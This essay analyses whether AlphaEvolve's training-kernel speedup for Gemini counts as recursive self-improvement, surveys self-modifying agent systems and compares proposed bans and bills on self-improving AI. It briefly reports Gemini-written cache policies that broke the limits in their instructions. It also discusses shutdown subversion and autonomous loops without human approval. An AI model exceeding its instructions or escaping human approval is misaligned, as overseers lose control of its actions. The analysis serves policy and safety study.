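Anthropic has published more figures than Google on how much AI contributes to AI research, and they look much larger than 1%. But Anthropic produced all of them itself, and most don't measure the cost of training.

Anthropic reports that in one of its tests, successive Claude models have gone from making a piece of training code about 3 times as fast to making it about 52 times as fast. This doesn't mean that Claude has made training the next Claude 52 times cheaper. If the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, the original code used at most about 2% of the processor's capacity. Google's kernel already had an expert-written tiling rule, so a 23% gain there may be the harder achievement. The test does suggest that newer models are better at this kind of work, and AlphaEvolve's loop depends on that improvement.

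In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% had taken a quarter of everyone's time and Claude did it instantly, the laboratory would work at most about 1.33 times as fast as before.

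Cunningham and colleagues cite two further figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, especially when it is written by an AI, which can easily write too much. The second figure, which is probably more telling, comes from comparing the choices that Claude and human researchers made in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. People still choose what to try next for AlphaEvolve when they select the problem and write the evaluator.

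Outside tests suggest a smaller effect. METR had six AI models try to speed up the NanoGPT training code, starting from a version that people had already heavily optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. METR estimates that human work costs $2,500 per 1% speedup, so $10,000 would have paid for a speedup of about 4%. The Decoder reported that the AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

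*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit it can reach, then is of little use until someone builds one with a longer arm. The tiling rule may have been an easy improvement to find, and a better Gemini should be able to find harder ones. For the loop to sustain itself, the savings from each round would have to produce a model good enough to find even larger savings in the next.

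## Whether this counts as self-improvement

Most definitions of self-improvement set no minimum strength for the feedback, so AlphaEvolve's small effect on Gemini doesn't rule it out. They differ on whether a system must improve itself or only produce a better successor.

### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good's machine doesn't have to change itself, because it designs other machines.

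Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", described a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence, including by changing its own architecture. It needn't start out smarter than people, because each improvement is supposed to help it make the next one.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter version in 2003, the Gödel machine. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the machine may rewrite its own software, even the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Der Spiegel (2026) notes that such proofs are extremely difficult in practice.

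By 2026 the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) was common in the industry and much vaguer. A TechCrunch headline of 28 May called RSI "the new AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and just as hard to pin down. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, connects it with efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI and others to automate AI research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, and others only when the process is fully autonomous. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, uses it for a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

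Researchers differ in much the same way. For self-improvement, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) requires only that an AI system contribute to improving the mechanisms that govern its future capabilities. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a model for machine-learning engineering, calls any work by AI on other AI systems or their hardware "AI for AI". The paper reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a sustained loop in which each upgraded system further improves the process that makes its successors.

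### Five tests

These definitions combine several conditions, which are easier to judge separately:

- What does the system change?
- Does the same system improve, or a successor?
- Who chose the goal?
- Who approved the change?
- Does the improvement make further improvement easier?

AlphaEvolve changed a rule for choosing tile sizes, but that rule is not part of AlphaEvolve. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes this point and adds that AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stays fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly classifies AlphaEvolve as evolution with a fixed improvement loop. The survey's defining criterion is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it makes the next one.

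AlphaEvolve can change its search procedure a little. It can let Gemini revise some of its own instructions, and it can evolve a search algorithm together with the solutions that algorithm searches for, so the search improves as it runs. But AlphaEvolve's control program and Gemini's weights stay the same throughout, and the tiling rule isn't part of either.

It's harder to say whether the same system improved. The Gemini model that proposed the tiling rule gained nothing from it, but Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as model-agnostic, meaning it can run on different language models. If "AlphaEvolve" means the whole system, including whichever Gemini model runs inside it, AlphaEvolve improves when Google installs a better model, just as a laboratory improves when it replaces a microscope with one it helped design. If the name means the control program together with one particular Gemini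 model, the benefit goes to a successor.

Google's engineers chose the goal. In a diagram of the system, Google DeepMind assigns the "What?" to humans and the "How?" to AlphaEvolve. Choosing goals is a real contribution, and current AI systems do it badly. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers and asked them to design and run the studies. The agents could do the engineering but didn't change course when an approach was clearly failing.

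*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three ways of approving a system's changes. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person may review every change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, an automatic test scores the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system validates and applies its own changes without human review. AlphaEvolve is human-on-the-loop. It can generate and reject thousands of candidates without anyone reading them, but Google decides whether to use the winner. Nearly all the systems in the survey work this way, so AlphaEvolve is not unusually autonomous.

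AlphaEvolve comes closest to meeting the criterion that improvement makes further improvement easier. Cheaper training can lead to a better Gemini, which can improve AlphaEvolve's searches, although one tiling rule probably contributes almost nothing. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even the whole AI industry's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

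A loop can also keep producing improvements without making later ones easier to find. *The Trinity* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly refines an AI agent's modules, writes new exercises for it and collects its attempts. Over four rounds, the agent's average score on the 28 benchmarks used for training rose from 39.1 to 73.2. The first round added 24.7 points, and the next three together added 9.4. On benchmarks not used for training, the first round added 15.6 points and the next three together added 6.4.

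### Systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a much clearer case of a system changing itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but its changes only have to do well on a benchmark, rather than be provably beneficial.

The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that calls a language model and can edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, studies its past results and current code, and writes an instruction about what to improve. The agent then edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Successful versions go into the archive, even if they aren't the best so far, because further edits may turn them into better ones.

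*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, rose from 14.2% to 30.7% after 80 rounds. The improved agent also makes the next edit to its own code. Because this editing is a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule does not directly improve its next search in this way.

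Other systems vary this design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, an agent that edits all of its own code. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by all of its descendants, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants can be a good parent.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the instruction-writing step for programming tasks, and the system can't change it. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction and is probably the strongest successor from 2026. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, one that does the task and one that edits the whole program, including itself.

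On Polyglot this made little difference. The hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7%, a slightly larger gain than the original system's but a lower final score. The benefit appeared on other tasks, such as predicting which research papers a conference would accept, where the hyperagents reached 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. When Zhang and colleagues kept the editing part fixed, the median result was zero. The starting agent also scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the comparison is less dramatic than it looks.

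A transfer experiment is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took the editing part from hyperagents that had worked on paper review and robotics, froze it, and had it build agents for the new task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The original editing part had a median gain of zero after 50 attempts, while the evolved one had a substantial gain. A further test indicated that nearly all of this gain came from better editing rather than a better starting agent. The evolved versions had added several features to themselves, including a persistent memory and a way to track their performance.

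The definitions of recursive self-improvement concern whether a system has become better at making improvements. Google could test this by giving AlphaEvolve the same problem twice, once with a Gemini model that had benefited from AlphaEvolve's savings and once with an otherwise identical model that had not. Google has not published such a comparison, and the difference might be too small to detect.

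Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language models stayed frozen, and people set the tests. In the main experiments, people also wrote the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

### Systems that retrain a model

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes a model's weights using training material the model writes itself. The model reads a passage and writes material about it, such as a list of implications. After training on this material, it answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards material that leads to better answers. SEAL reached 47.0% accuracy on these questions, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone, but it tended to forget earlier material as the updates accumulated.

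*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a longer loop. In each round, the system looks for a weakness in the latest version of the model, plans a change to the training data, and produces or downloads new examples. It checks their quality, retrains all the model's weights, and tests the result. It carries a memory of earlier experiments into the next round.

According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, A-Evolve-Training went furthest towards a closed loop. Over several weeks, it ran four rounds of post-training (the later stages of training) on a model with 30 billion weights, without human intervention. The system proposed the changes, launched the runs and selected what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed 8th of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its own measure of progress no longer matched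 the external score and began treating high values of that measure as a warning. But people had set the objective and the range of changes it could consider.

The closest commercial comparison with AlphaEvolve may be M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that M2.7 debugs code and adjusts settings in its own training process, and does 30% to 50% of the daily work on new versions under human direction. An internal version of the model also wrote the entire scaffold it works in. M2.7 therefore changes its own scaffold and can affect what later versions learn, whereas AlphaEvolve's tiling rule does neither. The 30% to 50% figure comes from MiniMax itself, and it measures M2.7's share of the work rather than any gain in speed.

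| System | What it changes | What improves | Who chose the goal | Who approves changes | Easier to improve further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, tiling rule | Code used in training Gemini | Later Gemini models | People | Automatic test, then people | Possibly, by very little |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | The next version of the agent | People | Automatic test | Yes, in programming |
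| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the part that edits | The next version of the agent | People | Automatic test, with human oversight | Yes, in a transfer test |
| SEAL | Its own weights | The same model, updated | People | Automatic test | It writes better training material |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training data and methods | The model it trains | People | The system itself | Not shown |

Judging by the table, a ban limited to direct self-modification might miss the more important kind of change. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents rewrite themselves, but their language models stay the same, which limits how far they can improve. AlphaEvolve improves the process that produces language models without modifying itself. Its gains have been tiny so far, but the model it runs on can be replaced with a newer one.

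### The case for calling it self-improvement

People who count AlphaEvolve's speedups as self-improvement generally look at the line of Gemini models as a whole. Google DeepMind does this when it says Gemini optimises its own training process, which is true of the line but not of any one model. Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's work on Google's infrastructure "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development".

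*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the complete research and development system instead of one AI agent. In the model, an increase in AI capability raises research productivity after a delay, and the strength of this loop depends on how much of the gain remains after the steps in between. This gives a reason to look at the whole development process, because it makes no difference whether the gain reaches the next model through edited weights or a faster kernel.

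Several people say that recursive self-improvement in this broad sense has already begun. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, calls it "a present phenomenon" in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He considers this view more grounded than the fear of runaway superintelligence. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form is under way and will become more sophisticated.

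The best evidence that such indirect loops can matter comes from Anthropic. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic commissioned an assessment from METR, which estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If this is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress even though people still directed the work. But Salvaggio and invertedpassion both advise caution, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful and was about to sell shares to the public.

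The broad definition includes AlphaEvolve, but Thickstun's version of it also covers a model that helps an engineer write ordinary training code. By that standard, almost every AI company now practises recursive self-improvement, so the label is little help in judging the danger.

### The case against

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* and *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution* both distinguish AlphaEvolve from systems that modify themselves. Scribner's definition would also exclude it, because people guide the process. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, described autonomous recursive self-improvement to the Los Angeles Times as an AI designing the next version of the system, then the next, and so on. That definition would exclude AlphaEvolve too, though he thinks AI companies are getting close to meeting it.

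The model that proposes the change doesn't benefit from it, which is a good reason not to call AlphaEvolve self-modifying. But this is a poor reason to deny that the process is self-improving, because it would also exclude Good's machine, which designs machines better than itself. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* likewise defines recursive self-improvement as a closed loop in which version one of a model produces version two, which produces version three.

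Humans set AlphaEvolve's goal, which is another argument against calling it self-improvement, but they also set the goals for the Darwin Gödel Machine, SEAL and A-Evolve-Training. Chen and colleagues distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which is judged by a fixed external test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system also changes the criteria by which it judges improvement. AlphaEvolve is clearly bounded. But if only open-ended systems count as self-improvement, nearly everything researchers have published under that name fails to qualify, including systems that rewrite their own code.

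The best argument against calling this self-improvement is that the tiling rule doesn't change what Gemini learns unless Google spends the saving on more training. It seems odd to say that a system has improved itself because its replacement costs less to train. If Google does spend the saving that way, the improvement still depends on a decision that AlphaEvolve had no part in.

Chen and colleagues caution that some of what looks like a model improving itself may come from the search program around it. They cite LEVI, a system that searches for programs as AlphaEvolve does, in which a better-designed search could replace a larger language model without losing quality. In AlphaEvolve's case, people wrote the search program.

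"Self-improvement" therefore fits the Gemini line loosely, if Google reinvests the savings, and "self-modification" doesn't fit the tiling work at all. Salvaggio argues that the boundaries people draw around a system help determine what they think it can do, and whether this counts as self-improvement largely depends on that boundary. The answer is no if the system is a single model and yes if it is Google DeepMind, including its engineers and chips, although much of that larger system is human.

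### Whether older tools already did the same

One difficulty with calling AlphaEvolve's feedback loop self-improvement is that computing has been full of such loops for decades, and hardly anyone found them alarming.

Engineers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so that it can compile itself. If an engineer adds an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 10% faster, and then uses the new version to compile the compiler, the compiler also runs 10% faster. The compiler has then improved itself in a more literal sense than AlphaEvolve has.

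Autotuners are an even closer match. ATLAS, a mathematical software library from the late 1990s, chose block sizes for matrix multiplication by timing different ones on the user's machine, which is nearly the same job that AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. When an autotuner speeds up the training of a neural network, and that network later helps it predict good settings, the autotuner has contributed to its own improvement.

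AlphaChip's layouts for earlier TPUs are another precedent. According to Google DeepMind, Jeff Dean called AlphaEvolve's circuit the "latest example" in his remark about TPU brains and bodies, implying that there were earlier ones. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) also suggests that recursive self-improvement may already be under way, partly because AI has helped to design AI for years.

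The usual reply is that AlphaEvolve is general and that its base model can improve with each round. The compiler example shows why the second point matters. If an engineer compiles the faster compiler with itself once more, the result is the same program. The build process for GCC, a widely used compiler, even checks for this by comparing two successive versions to make sure they match. The compiler got faster once, but no better at finding optimisations. Similarly, an autotuner stops when it has found the best settings on its list, and a better TPU might let AlphaChip run faster without improving its method for laying out chips.

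AlphaEvolve can in principle keep finding improvements, because a better Gemini may suggest changes that the old one would not have. Unlike a compiler, which only compiles code, it can also move on to a different problem when it runs out of improvements to one. It has worked on kernels, job scheduling, circuits and caches.

This reply holds for AlphaEvolve in general but not for the tiling rule. Taken alone, the rule is an autotuner's result in a more convenient form, and anyone who wasn't worried by ATLAS has no new reason to worry about it. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems where a computer can score the solutions, and the evidence that a newer Gemini makes it better at infrastructure work is weak.

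The reply also fits poorly with the history of chip design. For decades, engineers have designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. This loop is general, because faster computers help with nearly every part of the design, and it improves with each turn, because better chips can run better design software. It helped produce enormous growth in computing power, but people never lost control of it. So a loop can be general and use a tool that keeps improving without being dangerous.

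Chip design stayed under control because engineers still had to do much of the thinking, and engineers don't get twice as fast when their computers do. AI can take over some of that thinking. The Hindustan Times article says that designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it. AlphaEvolve took over a small piece of an engineer's work on Gemini, and MiniMax says that M2.7 does up to half of the daily work on its own next version. As AI's share of the work grows, the comparison with compilers and chip-design software becomes less reassuring, even if no single improvement is larger than the tiling rule.

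## What the proposed bans say, and whether they cover AlphaEvolve

Gemini generated a tiling rule for a kernel used in training, Google's engineers approved the rule, and a later Gemini trained about 1% faster. The proposed bans differ on whether they cover this because some depend on who did the work, some on whether a person approved it, and others on what kind of AI results.

These proposals are statements by scientists and campaigners, a declaration by governments, campaigners' plans, draft treaties, and bills in the US Congress. None is binding law. Some of the bills carry criminal penalties, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a vaguely worded ban on self-improving AI would probably cover less than its sponsors hope.

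### Bans on improvement without human approval

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading scientists from China and the West. Five have been held since 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024). One of its red lines rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the statement as "enacted", but that only means the group adopted it.

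The scientists' next sentence extends the red line to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", and a later Gemini is such a system. Without that sentence, the word "itself" would seem to exclude AlphaEvolve, because the tiling rule did not improve the Gemini model that proposed it.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule is not covered, because people approved and assisted the work. Engineers chose the kernel, supplied the evaluator and put the winning rule into use, and people started the training run that benefited. It's also a stretch to say that Gemini created the later model, since it contributed one small piece of code. But even if "creating" has a very broad meaning, the human approval is enough to exclude the tiling rule.

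A serious counterargument is that the engineers approved a faster kernel, not a better Gemini. If a search produced hundreds of small savings, and engineers checked each one only for speed and correctness, nobody would have approved their combined effect on the next model. On this reading, "explicit human approval" has to be approval of the improvement in AI itself. That might be a sensible rule, but it isn't what the sentence most naturally means. It would also be hard to use against Google, which advertised the effect on Gemini and so plainly understood it.

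The red line also concerns what a system is "able" to do, so whether a system crosses it depends partly on its permissions. AlphaEvolve can't put code into Gemini's training by itself. If Google let it deploy any kernel that passed an automatic test, it would gain part of the forbidden ability without any change to Gemini's weights.

Governments used similar wording two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* quotes the ministerial statement, supported by 28 countries, which lists "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as a source of severe risk. The statement does not ban anything. If governments turned it into a rule, it would not cover the tiling work for the same reason as before, and even more clearly, because "adaptation" suggests a system changing itself.

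The July 2026 *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* is narrower. It says that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. The assembly that produced it also discussed nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

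The declaration does not cover AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, for two reasons. First, the loop is not fully automated, because people act at several points between one Gemini and the next. Second, the declaration would allow even a fully automated loop if its operators could watch it and stop it. Even if the search for the tiling rule was fully automated, from the proposals to the selection of a winner, it improved only a kernel, and people are still needed to turn a better kernel into a better Gemini. A-Evolve-Training retrained a model without human intervention, so it fits "fully-automated" much better, though its operators could presumably have stopped it too.

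In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve", as well as models that alter their objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until the government has safeguards in place and an agency gives its approval.

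It is unclear whether this covers the tiling rule, because that depends on how a court reads "recursively self-improve". If the court looks at a single model, Gemini didn't improve itself, and Google has announced only one training saving of this kind, which is thin evidence of recursion. If it looks at the line of Gemini models, the loop fits the phrase, especially since Google's white paper describes Gemini as optimising its own training process. "On their own" would help Google if it applied to the whole list, but in Stan's wording it seems to apply to the changes in objectives and controls. A judge would have to go by the statute, and its definitions could easily differ from the summary.

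Khanna's plan also gives the power of approval to a federal agency, whereas the IDAIS red line lets Google's own engineers approve changes. An engineer's decision to deploy the rule would therefore be no defence if Khanna's ban applied. The agency would also license the training of models, so Google would need a licence to train the next Gemini whether or not AlphaEvolve had helped. Khanna based the plan on talks with safety non-profits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

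### Bans on AI that develops AI

In October 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is that AIs should not improve other AIs, so that the feedback between one generation and the next stays slow enough for people to supervise.

The plan has two limits that matter for AlphaEvolve. It forbids AI to have a major role in research or development that improves AI, but allows trivial help, such as an AI assistant correcting typos in a programmer's code. It also applies only to "found systems", which its authors explained in an online discussion are AI systems found through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to AIs or other code that people have written. This includes nearly all useful AI today, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because their weights come from an optimisation method.

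This definition separates AlphaEvolve from older tools. ATLAS, the library that chose block sizes by timing them, was a program that people wrote, so the ban would still allow it to tune code for training AI. AlphaEvolve does nearly the same job with a found system, and the result helps to produce another found system. Engineers' approval would not exempt it, since the condition concerns what the AI does.

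AlphaEvolve is therefore probably covered, though this depends mainly on what counts as "improving". Google could argue that a tiling rule doesn't improve Gemini, because it only makes Gemini cheaper to train and leaves what it learns unchanged. But the authors worry about the speed of the feedback loop, and cheaper training helps speed it up.

Google could also say that AlphaEvolve's role wasn't major. This is harder to answer because the plan doesn't say what to compare the role with. AlphaEvolve had a major role in writing the tiling rule, which would have taken engineers weeks or months, but a tiny one in developing Gemini. One critic of the plan thinks the boundary is hopelessly fuzzy, and would count a function that searches for good training settings as trivial. A tiling rule is not very different from that. But the better reading considers the AI's role in the specific job it did,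 because if the comparison is always with the whole model, a company could give AI a thousand small jobs, one at a time, without ever giving it a major role.

The same critic argued in the discussion that the condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful, and that it adds little protection beyond the plan's other conditions. AlphaEvolve illustrates the difficulty, because a condition strict enough to cover the tiling rule would also cover much ordinary programming with AI assistants, which is how AI laboratories now do most of their programming.

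Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Three parts of it could affect AlphaEvolve: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, and a halt to some dangerous capabilities. Casar's statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* lists "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" as one of those capabilities.

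On this description, the halt probably doesn't cover the tiling rule, though this is unclear. The answer depends on the words "instead of humans". People still developed the later Gemini, and AlphaEvolve replaced them only in choosing how to set the tile sizes. But Google presents the engineering time this saved as one of the benefits, and if "develop new AI" includes doing any substantial piece of the work, the halt could cover the rule.

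Casar also told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains the term as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input, which would exclude AlphaEvolve. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new department would help remove dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which have little in common with tuning a kernel.

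The pause would have a much more direct effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would stop development of the most advanced systems until the new department had written safety rules. Google would have no new frontier Gemini to train, so the tiling rule would have nothing to speed up. But the pause would apply equally if an engineer had written the rule by hand, so we can't infer from it whether the sponsors regard AlphaEvolve's work as self-improvement.

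The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Given these penalties, a court would want a clear definition before convicting anyone for using an AI to choose tile sizes. The bill was also unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Bans on superintelligence

Other proposals don't address how an AI is built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*, the prohibition would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

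A ban on the development of superintelligence doesn't cover the tiling rule. Neither AlphaEvolve nor the Gemini models that benefited from it are superintelligent in the usual sense of far surpassing people at nearly everything. The ban could cover the tiling rule only if "development" were read broadly. A company that openly intends to build superintelligence could be said to be developing it already, and then every part of the effort would count, including the kernels. But that reading would also ban the data centre's cooling system, and it would apply whether or not an AI had contributed.

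A ban like this gives little guidance about the steps that lead to superintelligence. Suppose that each of ten Gemini generations makes training the next one cheaper, and that the tenth is superintelligent. The ban would clearly apply to the tenth, but the harm its supporters fear might already have happened by then. The first nine would have been legal unless someone could show they were part of an attempt to build the tenth.

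*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to deal with this by banning attempts as well. Under Article I, countries may not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means". The draft cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, as a precedent.

Because the ban applies to superintelligence sought "by any means", it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI did the work. But the ban covers the tiling rule only if Google can be shown to "seek" superintelligence. A country that suspected Google of this could cite the ambitions of AI companies and the fact that each better Gemini helps with the next. Google could cite the treaty's preamble, in which the parties hope to preserve access to the benefits of AI that stays well clear of superintelligence. On Article I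 alone, Google has the better argument as long as Gemini remains a product with ordinary commercial uses.

The superintelligence ban in the Sanders–Casar bill also does not cover AlphaEvolve. Its definition covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. AlphaEvolve outperforms human experts at some tasks, but only where a computer can score the answer.

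### A definition that includes self-modification

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. It mentions self-modification, but only as one part of its definition of artificial superintelligence. An AI meets the definition if it has all three of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

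- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human performance across most domains.
- It can enable a device or software to potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

A system must have "all" three characteristics to be covered, and AlphaEvolve falls far short of that. It pursues one narrow objective at a time, set by people. The wording about self-modification is loose, since "potentially" and "plausibly" could cover a lot of software. But the tiling rule is not one of AlphaEvolve's own functions, people reviewed it, and it has no obvious bearing on human control. Even a reader who counted Gemini's training code among Gemini's "own functions" would still have to show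 the other two characteristics.

The definition also has a limited effect, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million per day. The programme would also prepare options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as "an exciting step" but notes a few small problems.

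So the bill wouldn't forbid AlphaEvolve's work, but it could lead to its disclosure. The Energy Secretary could ask Google for a system's underlying code and for detailed information about its training, which might well include a tiling rule and where it came from. The Secretary would also have to report on the "automated AI development capabilities" found in testing. Outsiders don't currently know which version of Gemini benefited from AlphaEvolve's work.

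These provisions would apply to Gemini only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the bill's threshold for an advanced system. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel does the same multiplications in less time, so it doesn't change the operation count of a given training run. A better choice of tiles may avoid some wasted work on empty space, which would lower the count slightly if regulators included that work. If Google uses the saved time for more training, the count goes up. With 1% more training, a run planned at 0.995 × 10²⁶ operations would reach about 1.005 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold.

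A better learning algorithm has the opposite effect. If an AI found a way to train an equally good model with a third of the arithmetic, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would shrink to about 0.67 × 10²⁶ and drop out of the bill's scope. An AI could therefore contribute much more to its successor than AlphaEvolve did and leave that successor with less oversight. The bill lets the Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

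The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this covers some of the processor-cache policies that Gemini wrote for AlphaEvolve, because they broke the limits in its instructions, though a court or regulator would probably ignore such minor cases. It doesn't cover the tiling rule, which sped up Gemini's training, because that rule did what the engineers wanted. A definition based on disobedience can therefore miss self-improvement entirely, since an AI can improve its successors while following its instructions.

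### Limits on computing power and efficiency

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely. The team is mainly concerned that developers won't learn to control such systems in time. The draft would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and it would also limit research that makes AI more efficient.

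Both limits are needed, because a cap on computing power alone would gradually stop working. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a third each year, then after one year a training run at the legal maximum could match a run that would take three times as much computing power today, and after two years, nine times as much.

The limit on efficiency research covers the tiling rule because finding a faster way to run a training kernel is research into making AI development more efficient. Gemini proposed the rule and engineers approved it, but neither fact affects whether the limit applies. It would also apply if an engineer had found the rule without AI.

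Google's best reply would be that the limit is meant to cover research that changes how models learn, and that routine work on kernels is engineering. Better learning algorithms undermine a cap on operations because they get more out of each one. A tiling rule leaves the number of operations in a training run the same, so it doesn't undermine the cap.

That reply is reasonable but not quite good enough, because a halt also has to deal with people who break it in secret, and a faster kernel helps them. With a 1% saving, a hidden data centre with 1,000 chips could do the work of about 1,010. A gain of ten chips would not justify a treaty, but a system that kept finding such savings could in principle double the output of hidden chips that had been running at half their capacity. Drafters therefore have a reason to include kernels in a halt.

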